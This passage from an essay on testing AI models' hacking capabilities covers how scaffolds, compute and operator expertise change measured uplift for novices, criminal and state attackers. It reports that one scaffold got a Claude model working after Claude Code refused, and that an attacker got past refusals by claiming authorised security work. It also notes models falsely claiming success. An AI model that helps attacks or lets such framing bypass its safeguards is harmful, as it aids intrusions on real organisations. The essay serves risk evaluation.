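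A skilled team would have far more than $36. At the study's price of about $4.50 per GPU-hour, the criminal team's $10,000 development budget would buy roughly 2,200 GPU-hours, nearly 280 times what $36 buys. That would pay for hundreds of redesigns. The team could also fix problems by hand.

### Testing the same model in two scaffolds

Human expertise can make a much larger difference than retries, at least on tasks with many steps. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested a toolkit of the same name on 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers compared it with the best earlier scaffold they could find, with Claude Sonnet 4 in both and five trials of up to 75 minutes per network.

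In the earlier scaffold, the model wrote its own commands and followed instructions the researchers had prepared with an expert from a leading AI company. In Incalmo, the model chose a general step, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carried it out. The toolkit also recorded what the model had learned about the network and suggested routes through it.

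With Incalmo, the model reached at least one important machine or file on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 using the earlier scaffold. A network counted if any of its five trials succeeded, which is generous, but with Incalmo all five trials succeeded on 28 networks. The model captured every important machine or file on only 9 networks.

The researchers then removed parts of the toolkit to see which mattered, using ten networks and ten models. Without the general steps, no model succeeded on any network. Without the record and suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it had to carry out every step itself instead of relying on the conventional programs. So the toolkit's advantage came largely from security knowledge that people had already built into it.

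A criminal team with one experienced hacker could plausibly have built something similar. Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of code, which would take eight person-weeks to write at 200 lines a day. That is exactly the time the invented team can spare. The estimate leaves out the time the researchers spent on the design, but the team no longer has to repeat that work because Singer and colleagues have published both the design and the code. The grade for this team has therefore changed from "buildable within budget" to "downloadable".

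Anthropic warned that the published toolkit would still need new tools to threaten real networks, and the simulated networks had no defenders. Singer and colleagues provide one useful result for the team's baseline. Caldera, an established attack program with over 1,000 built-in actions and no language model, largely failed when they tried it on ten of the networks. But without a model, the toolkit's own programs might do better than Caldera did.

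The Equifax runs with standard tools suggest why a newer model may need less of this help. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got stuck exploring the attacker's own computer and never scanned the target. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded, it recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote the attack itself. Discussing this result in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) stresses that the tools were widely available and open-source. For this network, the newer model could supply knowledge that the earlier one had needed from the toolkit. Anthropic notes that the flaw dates from 2017 and is well documented, so the result is weaker evidence about flaws the model hasn't seen.

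Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious software flaws in early testing without custom scaffolding. This is a company's account of its own model, and finding a flaw in code is a narrower task than attacking a whole network. But it is a good reason to repeat the comparison with each new model, since the 34-network gap between two scaffolds for Sonnet 4 could be much smaller for its successors.

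### Against professionals on a real network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* ran its comparison on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses and asked them to spend at least ten hours on it. They ran AI agents on the same network and scored every valid finding by how difficult and how serious it was.

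GPT-5 scored 53 points in ARTEMIS, 39 in Codex and 19 in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. The best of the ten professionals scored 111. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several companies' models came second overall with 95. The three GPT-5 results are better evidence about scaffolds because they all used the same model.

This difference didn't appear on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking challenges. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of them in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. ARTEMIS mainly helps a model plan and keep track of a long job, and a CTF task on a single machine needs little of either. A tester who tried both scaffolds on Cybench and kept the simpler one would have badly underestimated what a team could do on a real network.

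Incalmo, also running GPT-5, found nothing on the university's network. It got stuck in early scanning because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. The toolkit had succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks in its own benchmark, but that success didn't carry over to a network its makers hadn't designed. Held-out tasks should therefore sometimes come from people who didn't build the toolkit.

Refusals also affected the comparison, because Claude Code refused the job while ARTEMIS got the same Claude model to work on it. Part of a scaffold's apparent advantage may therefore come from getting around safeguards. This matters for a team that depends on a commercial service, but much less for one that runs an open model with its safeguards removed.

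The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, which made the target unusually easy in that respect for both the professionals and the agents. The study also had too few participants and runs for proper tests of statistical significance. The 15-point difference between ARTEMIS and Codex could shrink in a larger study, though the contrast with Cybench would be harder to attribute to these limitations.

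The researchers released ARTEMIS with the study in December 2025, so a criminal team with a competent programmer could have used it from then on. Running it for 16 hours with GPT-5 cost $291, so the running cost was never the obstacle. Before the release, the team would have needed people who understood both AI agents and hacking to build a similar tool. The researchers argue that such tools are easy to create. If so, a skilled team could have built one earlier, but the researchers were also justifying their decision to publish theirs.

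### Private scaffolds and vendors' claims

A state team might have a better scaffold than any published one. The closest visible comparison is a commercial product, XBOW's automated system for finding weaknesses in its customers' software. de Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, claim that GPT-5 was far more capable in XBOW's platform than OpenAI's own tests suggested. In those tests, GPT-5 did about as well as its predecessor o3 on CTF tasks and could not complete any of the simulated network attacks unaided.

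XBOW, a vendor, reports that its own product's success rate on an internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79% when the company replaced a mixture of Claude and Gemini models with GPT-5. It also reports that the new version broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same amount of time.

Both of these comparisons changed the model and kept the scaffold the same. They are evidence that GPT-5 was better than the earlier models at XBOW's tasks, but they don't measure how much the platform added. The gap between XBOW's and OpenAI's results doesn't measure the platform's contribution either, because the two companies used different tasks. To measure it, someone would have to run GPT-5 in a plain scaffold on XBOW's benchmark, or in XBOW's platform on OpenAI's tests.

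The claim is still plausible. XBOW's security and AI specialists built tools that suit language models, agents that specialise in different types of flaw, and a coordinator to direct them. This division of labour resembles the one in ARTEMIS. The ranking of the models also seems to depend on the scaffold. OpenAI saw little difference between GPT-5 and o3, whereas de Moor and Ziegler say they "didn't get much joy out of" o3 but made large gains with GPT-5.

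The platform isn't open-source, and a four-person criminal team probably couldn't reproduce it in eight person-weeks. XBOW (2026) has also argued for restricting such tools to registered companies that have passed identity checks. The team might get in with a front company or stolen credentials, but a tester would need evidence of this before assigning it more than the lowest grade. A well-funded state team could hire similar specialists and build its own version, so the platform is a reasonable stand-in for that team.

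The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports a more recent test, in which the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models attack a live corporate network. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack unaided, but the 15th-ranked model matched it when given an attack scaffold. This too is a company's own test, but if the result holds up, a ranking of unaided models is a poor guide to what a skilled team could do with them, especially since the scaffold was cheap enough for the criminal team as well as a state.

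### Checking whether more effort still helps

Evaluators who claim that a team couldn't get much more out of a model need to show how the score changed as they put in more work. They can log their hours and test the scaffold at regular points on a reserved set of practice tasks. Suppose the score is 30% after 40 hours, 44% after 80, 51% after 160 and 53% after 320. The last doubling of effort added only two percentage points. The evaluators then run the held-out tasks once and use that result as the final score.

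Small test sets make a flat curve hard to recognise. With 36 tasks, an average of 0.58 could be up to 16 percentage points above or below the average for similar tasks in general. The confidence intervals Wei and colleagues published don't include this uncertainty, because they cover only variation between runs on the same tasks. To find out whether a change helped, evaluators should run the old and new versions several times each on the same tasks and look at which tasks' results changed.

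A curve can also flatten for reasons that wouldn't stop a skilled team. In the Princeton study, longer runs stopped helping after 40 rounds, but prompt refinement still improved the agent because it could get the agent out of a failed approach. Evaluators may also have run out of ideas, which they can check by giving an engineer who hasn't worked on the scaffold a fixed number of hours to improve it. If the newcomer quickly adds ten points, the plateau was due to the original team. If the agent already solves nearly every task, a better scaffold can't raise the score much, so the evaluators need harder tasks.

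Performance may not plateau as computing increases. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing used during the attack, so each tenfold increase added about the same amount, and AISI saw no levelling off. If a tenfold increase adds 12 percentage points, doubling the computing adds about 3.6.

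In this situation, the evaluators can't truthfully report that more computing no longer helps. They should stop at the reference actor's budget and also publish the scores at several smaller budgets, so that readers can see how steeply the scores are still rising.

### Adding a margin for a better team

If the evaluators matched the criminal team's 320 hours and $200 per target, and the curve for engineering time had flattened, there is little reason to raise the result. Adding a margin makes sense when the reference actor could put in clearly more work or skill than the evaluators did. This will usually be true of a state team, and it can be true of a criminal team if the evaluators had to stop early or had nobody with real attack experience.

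The effort curves give a first estimate of its size. Suppose the agent solves 50% of the held-out tasks, and the test is meant to represent a state team with eight times the engineering hours and 100 times the computing. Eight times the hours is three doublings, which would add 6 percentage points at two points each. A hundredfold increase in computing is two tenfold steps, which would add 24 points at the rate in the previous example. The state team's score might be between 74% and 80%. A better scaffold often needs fewer tokens, so the two gains may overlap, and the lower figure therefore counts only the gain from computing.

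Such an extrapolation assumes that the team does more of what the evaluators did. A team of better hackers might have an idea that adds 20 points in a week, as newcomers to a project sometimes do. If two independent groups of evaluators reach 50% and 62% with the same budget, the 12-point difference roughly shows how much the score depends on who does the work, and the tester should use the higher score before adding any margin for extra resources. A margin for extra work doesn't cover a private collection of unpublished flaws, which is a different kind of advantage.

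The tester should report the margin separately from the measured score. If a developer has decided to restrict a model at 70%, a measured 50% falls below that threshold, but the estimated 74 to 80% is above it. The developer can then restrict the model or pay for a test with a stronger team. Adding an unexplained 30 points to the score would hide that choice. A general warning is not enough either. In a statement about GPT-5 that de Moor and Ziegler quote, OpenAI says the results "likely represent lower bounds", but a reader can't tell whether the true figure is two points higher or forty points higher.

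Test conditions can also make attackers look better than they are. The networks in the Incalmo study had no defenders, so the scores may overstate how well an attacker would do against a well-defended company, even if a state team has a better toolkit. Adding a margin for the team's skill doesn't correct for this, and the tester shouldn't assume the two errors cancel. It is better to run some of the tasks with active defences and measure how much the score falls.

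## Matching the test to a novice

Evaluators can easily fall short of a skilled team's ability when they stand in for one, but they are more likely to exceed a novice's ability, because they know much more about hacking than a novice does. Some of that knowledge can get into the test unintentionally.

To limit this, they can recruit real novices, give them the model and watch what happens. Or they can run an off-the-shelf agent themselves, with instructions a novice could have written, and interfere as little as possible.

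Testing with people costs far more than testing with an agent. In RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute, 157 participants got eight hours for the harder challenges. If everyone had used all eight, paying them $20 an hour for about 1,250 hours of work would have cost $25,000. Someone also has to study what the participants did. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) spent more than 170 hours labelling the behaviour in 168 chat logs from a single event for *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*. An agent run costs a few dollars, and evaluators can repeat it for each new model.

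A trial can miss what a determined attacker would do, because volunteers who get stuck have little reason to keep going. Its results also describe only the models available when it began. An agent run provides no baseline, and it leaves out the work a novice has to do around the agent, such as installing it, deciding what to ask, noticing that it is stuck and knowing when it has succeeded.

### Meta's early trial

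Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) tried the first approach in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered. Half were specialists in offensive security, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a simulated attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with the model in a chat window. The researchers counted the phases each person completed in each attack.

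With the model, the non-specialists completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while the specialists completed 6% fewer. Neither change in completed phases was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret. Everyone worked without the model first, so what they learned in that hour could have helped them in the next and inflated the measured uplift. Meetings that sometimes cut into the second hour could have lowered it, as could the model's long answers, which some participants didn't like to interrupt because they wanted the observers to have complete output. Having half the participants start with the model would have balanced out the practice effect, but not the effect of the long answers.

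Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 models attack a machine by themselves. In 85 runs, every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. A tester in 2024 would therefore have reached much the same conclusion from these runs as from the tests with people.

### RAND's trial

RAND's trial avoided the practice effect by using separate groups. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised controlled trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Chance decided which half of the participants got AI tools, so any other differences between the groups were due to luck. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

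Participants worked through three "attack chains", each a series of questions that together make up a complete operation. The chains increased in difficulty and covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most uplift estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant in any skill group.

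A statistically insignificant result from a trial this size is compatible with a fairly large effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices and AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%. These figures are invented to give the same 18-point difference. The 95% confidence interval would run from about minus 3 to 39 points. To detect an 18-point effect four times out of five, a trial would need about 110 novices in each group.

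The harder chains are even less useful for measuring uplift. If a chain is too difficult for anyone to finish, AI could improve people's work a good deal, but the improvement wouldn't show up in a count of completed attacks. Results on individual questions are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, a pattern that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on.

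Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, while technical participants who finished were 1.4 times as fast. Neither speed-up was statistically significant. Both comparisons leave out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some slower people finish, the real gain in speed could be larger.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request. Of those, 40% had to follow up at least three times, so refusals seriously slowed about a fifth of the whole AI group. These delays are realistic for a novice with an ordinary subscription, but less so for one who goes to an underground market to buy access to a model with its safeguards disabled.

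### The retest with an agent

The models in the trial were already old when RAND published it in May 2026. In June, Sperisen and colleagues published a retest of the same challenges, using Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

The agent solved each of them in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers say their prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. Their main intervention was to work around programs that had stopped responding.

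Much more changed between the studies than the model.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chat window | Claude Code |
| Who operated it | Novices and technical participants | Researchers |
| Time | Eight hours for the harder challenges | Under an hour per challenge |
| Group without AI | Yes | No |

The trial provides the baseline that the retest lacks. Almost nobody in its control groups completed the harder chains, so a novice's baseline on them is close to zero. If novices could get as much out of Claude Code as the researchers did, their uplift would be nearly 100 percentage points.

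Sperisen and colleagues go further and conclude that users with no hacking expertise can now solve all of these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. No such user took part, though the claim is plausible given how little the researchers say they did. The researchers had also just run a five-month trial with these challenges, so they knew that each one had a solution and could tell a promising run from a hopeless one. A novice who sees a program hang might restart it, wait for hours or decide that the attack has failed.

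The researchers also noticed one model continuing an attack that a different model had started on the same target, which saved time and money. They warn that agents could exploit systems that someone else has already partly broken into. The head start is also a flaw in the test, since a first attacker wouldn't have it. Evaluators should restore the target to its original state before each run, unless leftover access is part of the scenario.

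### The same models in a chat window and in agents

Both the newer models and the agent may have contributed to the difference between RAND's studies. The competition that Tang and colleagues studied offers some evidence of how much each contributed, because people and agents there used the same models.

The 24-hour event took place on a university campus and had 17 previously unpublished challenges. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and got a chat assistant with a choice of Claude models. The researchers ran the same models in four agents.

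Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600 of the 7,700 available points, enough for third place among the human teams. Among participants with no experience in either AI or hacking competitions, 85% solved at most one challenge.

The chat logs suggest why. Participants usually ran the assistant's proposed commands at once and pasted back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions after reading them. In effect, they did a scaffold's job by hand. On hard challenges, people with little security knowledge often gave the assistant too little context at the start and then spent a long time on an approach that could not work.

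This suggests that the change of interface explains part of RAND's result. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, was also used in the competition, where it scored 4,300 points in a company's private agent. It could evidently do a lot without a person relaying commands, but the challenges were different and novices can't download that agent.

The comparison wasn't controlled, because agents got up to three attempts at each challenge and the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to tools. They also measured "AI expertise" by how many security challenges a participant had already solved with AI, which partly measures security skill. They didn't give any novices one of the agents.

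How much an agent helped also depended heavily on the model. The private agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5 but only 1,100 with the older Haiku 3.5. The effects of the model and the interface can't simply be added together, so a trial has to vary both.

### A trial that separates the effects

The simplest suitable design randomly assigns each novice to one of four groups, which use either the old or the new model in either a chat window or an agent. Here are invented completion rates for such a trial.

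| | Chat window | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 25% |
| New model | 20% | 75% |

RAND's two studies correspond to the top left and bottom right cells, except that researchers operated the agent in the second study. Those two cells alone show that the rate rose by 65 points, but not why it rose.

With all four cells, the tester can divide up the increase. The new model adds 10 points in the chat window, and the agent adds 15 points to the old model. The remaining 40 points appear only when novices have both. Statisticians call this the interaction, and it is the difference between what the agent adds to each model:

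(75 − 20) − (25 − 10) = 40.

These numbers affect whether restricting the new model is worthwhile. If the agent alone accounted for most of the increase, novices with an older model could get much of the benefit by installing a better scaffold, and restricting the new model would achieve little. If the interaction were large, so that most of the gain required both the agent and the new model, restricting the new model would prevent most of it, at least until someone published a scaffold that worked as well with the old one.

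The trial also needs a fifth group with no AI, to measure the novices' baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used internet access as the comparison in a study of novices on biology tasks. That is sensible for hacking too, since a real novice would at least search the web.

A sixth group, in which researchers run the new model in the agent as RAND did, would show how much the operator matters. If the researchers completed 95% of the challenges and novices completed 75%, the researchers' skill would account for the 20-point difference. Testers could use that gap to adjust the results of later agent runs on similar tasks, without recruiting novices each time. They would need to recheck the adjustment after a few months, because newer agents might need less help from the operator.

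Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 50 novices in each of the four cells, the 40-point interaction would have a margin of error of about 22 points. If a trial split RAND's 157 participants among the first five groups, with about 31 in each, the margin would be 28 points. A trial of that size could detect a 40-point interaction but would often miss a 20-point one.

Poorly chosen tasks can ruin the design even with enough people. RAND's harder chains were too difficult for nearly everyone in 2025, and the agent solved all of them in 2026. On chains like these, several cells could have success rates close to 0% or 100%, which would hide any differences between them. The tester should try the tasks on a few people first, include some tasks of medium difficulty, and score the intermediate steps.

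Participants in the agent groups should install the agent themselves, and the time this takes should count towards their limit. Sperisen and colleagues expect some non-technical users to find installation daunting but point out that a chatbot can help them through it. A tester who hands out computers with a working agent would not learn how many people give up at this stage. Recording installation failures separately is useful because a one-click installer could remove them without any change to the model.

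### Who counts as a novice

The participants in these studies were novices in different senses. Meta's participants had technical jobs, and most of those in the campus competition studied computer science or cybersecurity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) uses the word a little more loosely. Its subject was one of the two authors, a computer science student who had never tried hacking but had about six years of work experience with computer systems.

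She used an open-source hacking agent on five challenges from an Austrian competition and solved four. On one of the four, the agent couldn't use a standard debugging program properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand. That challenge took her seven hours and 19 attempts. She gave up on the fifth after ten hours and 20 attempts.

Someone without her background might have failed at the calculation and lost that challenge too. She had also practiced on easier tasks first and had a co-author who already knew the tool. The study shows that an experienced IT worker could use a fairly early agent, with models that were old by 2026, to solve beginner-level and some harder tasks. It doesn't show how much the agent added, because she never tried comparable tasks without it.

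Evidence on whether beginners gain more than experts is mixed. RAND found tentative signs that they do. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite. In a competition with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams, experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Hack The Box, which ran the competition, suggests that beginners may lack the knowledge to check an agent's output and the skill to direct it. But teams that enter a competition with an agent may differ from other teams in many ways, so this is weaker evidence about cause than even a small randomised trial.

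A tester should describe the novice's background in as much detail as the budget. "Has never hacked anything" covers both a systems engineer and someone who has never opened a command line, and an agent that gets stuck halfway could be useful only to the engineer. If the decision concerns the general public, computer science students are the wrong sample, even if they are easy to recruit.

### How expertise leaks into the test

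When evaluators run an agent on a novice's behalf, they make many small decisions, any of which may draw on knowledge the novice lacks. A full log helps to find the ones that do. It should contain the machine's starting state, every message and command with a timestamp, and every run, including those the evaluators abandoned.

The wording of the prompts is an obvious thing to check, because real prompts can be very vague. The attacker in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) gave instructions such as "recon this" and left the agent to work out the rest. In the campus competition, people most often pasted in the whole challenge with a phrase like "solve this". An evaluator who writes "check the login form for a database flaw" has already done part of the diagnosis.

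A tester can find this in the log by searching for technical terms that appear in an operator's message before they appear in the task description or the agent's output. A prompt that is merely better organised than a novice's is harder to notice. *(Work in Progress) Building evaluations for cybersecurity assistance* bases its test prompts on how its author and a security expert ask models for help, and acknowledges that two people are unlikely to be fully representative. It would be better to collect prompts from people with the novice's background who haven't seen the solution, run the agent with each prompt and report the spread of results.

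Wording also affects refusals. In the campus competition, 91% of the errors caused by safeguards were in the logs of people new to AI. An evaluator who knows which phrases trigger a refusal can avoid refusals entirely. If the evaluators' log has no refusals and novices run into several on the same task, the evaluators' phrasing has probably helped. But some beginners find such phrasing too. The attacker in the Help Net Security report got past most refusals by claiming to do authorised security work.

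The choice of target is easier to overlook, because the designer of a hacking challenge makes it before the agent starts. The agent then knows that the machine has an exploitable weakness, whereas a real attacker may spend days on systems that have none. Irregular found agents highly proficient at directed tasks but got different results with a more realistic, less directed approach. The first message gives away the target if it names a single machine, file or service. The tester can include several machines, leave some of them without known weaknesses and let the novice or the agent choose where to begin. The tester can then see from the log how much time went on the wrong machines.

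When evaluators have installed a tool in advance, its commands work the first time even though the log contains no step installing it. The tester can compare the software on the machine with what comes with an ordinary computer and the agent's standard installation, and should have a reason for anything extra. A novice can download an operating system with hacking tools already installed, but only if they know it exists.

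This leak matters less if the agent can install what it needs. Tang and colleagues found that the agents with free use of the command line, including Claude Code, did better than two specialised hacking agents with restricted or fixed sets of tools. A tester can check whether the leak matters by repeating a few runs on a computer without the tools preinstalled. If the agent downloads the missing programs and still succeeds, installing them in advance saved it time but didn't provide the skill.

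Rescuing the agent from dead ends is probably the most serious leak of expertise, because one sentence from an expert can save a stuck run. In the log, a rescue may appear as a long pause, then an operator's message, then a change in the agent's direction. Restarting a frozen program takes much less knowledge than telling the agent to try another service, so testers should count the two separately. They can also list the permitted interventions in advance, such as restarting any command that produces no output for ten minutes and replying "go on" whenever the agent stops to ask what to do.

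Starting again can also be a rescue. The usual formula for success in several attempts applies only if every run begins with a clean memory, and novices don't always start fresh. Among the weakest teams in the campus competition, people commonly asked for the whole solution again in the same conversation, where the model could still see its failed attempts. This succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices' requests in general. Evaluators who give a simulated novice ten fresh runs are assuming that the novice knows to open a new session, and they can check in the log whether real novices do. Evaluators also need to log the runs they stopped early, since quietly abandoning a bad run and keeping the next one has the same effect as a rescue.

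Finally, the test may spare the novice from having to judge whether an attack worked. In a hacking challenge, finding the flag shows that it did. Real targets rarely provide such a clear signal, and models make false claims. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a false positive rate of about 30% when it used leading models to look for flaws in its own products, although the rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the systems being searched. Security companies got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings.

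How much a false claim of success sets a novice back depends on the attack. A novice can easily check whether a stolen password works, and wasting three attempts in ten is a small setback. A failed attempt that sets off an alarm is worse. The tester should check the log to see what ended the run. If the checking software ended it, the tester can count how often the agent had wrongly claimed success before that. A more realistic test would hide the software's result until the novice declares the attack finished, then score both the attack and the novice's judgement.

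To measure how much a leak of expert help changed the score, the tester can save the state of the run just before the expert intervened and continue from there ten times without the intervention. If the agent still succeeds in nine of the ten, the help made little difference, but if it succeeds in only one, the original success was mostly due to the expert and the tester shouldn't count it as something a novice could have done.

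## Stating the attacker in a report, and checking the claim

A final score doesn't show which attacker the evaluators had in mind, how long they worked on the scaffold, whether the model's safeguards were on, or whether any runs were thrown out because an expert rescued them. An actor statement is the part of a report that gives this information. It fits on a page or two, and evaluators who set limits in advance and kept full logs already have nearly everything they need to write it.

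### What the statement contains

The statement should first give the attacker and their goal, for example a criminal team that extorts small companies, and then the attacker's skill, staff, time and money. Evaluators can copy these from the description they wrote before the test, but they should also report what they actually used. If they allowed 320 hours for the scaffold and stopped at 200, they tested a weaker team than the one they described.

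A report should state which level of model access the attacker has, not just whether safeguards were on or off, because developers offer the same model with different restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra completed requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates an attack on a known flaw. It completed 2.4% of them without Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, and 92% with it. An attacker who steals a vetted defender's account can therefore get far more help with exploits than one with an ordinary subscription, even if both use the same scaffold.

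Sometimes a model other than the one being tested answers a request. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when Anthropic blocks a high-risk hacking request to Claude Fable 5.2, the older Opus 4.8 responds instead. The statement should name the model that answered and give the number of refusals.

Each part of the scaffold, including the assembly, needs a source and a dated grade of evidence.

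Target-specific information is awkward to report, because describing a hint can give away the task. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a system for scoring the difficulty of simulated attacks, has a table that rates how widely an attacker has to search for information. A 0 means the task gives the exact address and service to attack, and a 10 means a hardened target that actively hides from scouting. A tester could use these scores to report that the reference actor would face a 5 and that the agent faced a 0.

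The scoring formula also gives an idea of how much a hint matters. If a step takes two skills, with difficulties *a* and *b*, its score is

ln(e^*a* + e^*b* − 1),

so the harder skill mostly determines the result. Suppose a flaw scores 3 for exploitation and 5 for all the scouting needed to find it. The step scores 5.1, which Irregular classes as medium and suitable for an experienced researcher. If the evaluators supply everything the scouting would have turned up, *b* falls to 0 and the step scores 3.0, which is within a newcomer's reach. Irregular calls the scale subjective, but even a rough score tells readers more than "limited information about the target".

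The tester should also state how many times a person intervened. OpenAI describes some of its tests of Astra as having "minimal human interaction besides an initial prompt", which could mean no further messages or a dozen. The tester should count restarts, approvals and advice separately and say whether the person who intervened knew the solution.

The last two fields limit what readers can conclude from the result. One names the attackers it doesn't cover, and the other gives a date or event after which someone should redo the test.

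### One test, two statements

The invented test with 40 tasks produces two statements. Suppose evaluators finish it in November 2026.

| Field | Novice | Criminal team |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with no hacking experience who wants to break into a small firm | Four people who extort companies for money |
| Skill, time and money | Can install software and follow a guide; two weekends, $200 | Good programmers, one with hacking experience; six weeks, $50,000 |
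| What the evaluators used | No scaffold work; one run per task, limited to $200 | 310 hours and $9,000 on the scaffold; up to $200 per task |
| Model access | Ordinary subscription, safeguards on; 7 tasks ended in a refusal and count as failures | Ordinary accounts, safeguards on; 45 of the 310 hours went on refusals |
| Source of the scaffold | Commercial coding agent, unchanged: observed in use | Public security programs: downloadable. Coordinating software, tuning and assembly: buildable within budget |
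| Target-specific information | The machine's address | The address and the software versions, which the team could learn by scouting |
| Human interventions | Evaluators ran the agent with prompts collected from novices; 9 restarts, 14 replies of "go on", no advice | A reviewer who didn't know the solutions approved major steps, taking about 4 minutes per run |
| Result | 10 of 40 tasks, against 0 without AI | 24 of 40 tasks, against 16 without AI |
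| Not covered | Novices who can't install the agent or can't tell whether an attack worked; anyone with a better scaffold | State teams; teams with private collections of unpublished flaws; people and agents working on a task together |
| Redo | By February 2027, or when a public scaffold does clearly better on the practice tasks | By May 2027, or when a similar team turns up with better tooling |

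The evaluators can now write a conclusion for each attacker. For the novice, they can write, "Using only what a novice has, we solved 10 of 40 tasks with the model, and novices without AI solved none. No novice operated the agent." For the team, they can write, "In a scaffold that a four-person criminal team could build, the model solved 24 of 40 tasks, and such a team solved 16 without AI."

A reader of the novice version can see its main weakness, that evaluators ran the agent. The team's uplift of 20 percentage points depends more on the grade "buildable within budget", so someone who thinks the scaffold would take such a team 1,000 hours to build can reject the figure without disputing anything about the model.

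The statement about the novice has the earlier date because someone could publish a scaffold as good as the custom one at any time, whereas the team can already build its own.

### When to redo the test

A finding that a model can do something usually stays true longer than a finding that it can't. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version of the model completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. By June, it would have been wrong to cite the April failure as a limit on Mythos.

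Trends in capability can help a tester choose a date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task leading models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. At the faster rate, the length grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, and two later models exceeded that trend. Anthropic expects to publish its risk reports every three to six months, and six months seems a sensible maximum for an actor statement too.

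A new scaffold, a large price cut or a change in safeguards should bring the date forward, because each can change what an attacker gets from the same model. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer blocks on hacking requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, and many of the removed blocks may have been false alarms. But a tester who recorded seven refusals with Fable 5.1 can't assume that a novice would get seven with Fable 5.2.

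The event has to be specific enough that someone would notice it, such as "when any public agent solves 15 of the 40 practice tasks," which the tester can check every month with a few runs. With a vague event like "when capabilities change significantly," anyone can decide that it hasn't happened.

### Reading three reports on hacking tests

Readers can often reconstruct part of an actor statement from a report that doesn't have one. The table does this for AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview, the tests OpenAI's experts ran on Astra, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same model.

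| Field | AISI | OpenAI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Not named | Not named for these tests | Not named |
| Time and money | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks | 41 hours for a browser, up to 12 for an operating system; no cost given | Only a comparison with the cost of an older model |
| Model access | Not stated | Not stated in the description of these tests | Not stated |
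| Scaffold | Not described | Standard Codex, up to 64 subagents | Not described |
| Target-specific information | Access to the network | Source code and working copies of the target | A goal, with no planted flaw or set route |
| Human interventions | Not counted | Experts supervised but could not advise | Not stated |
| Stated limits | No active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms | First browser success was against a build without some protections | One browser protection switched off; no success against fully hardened targets |

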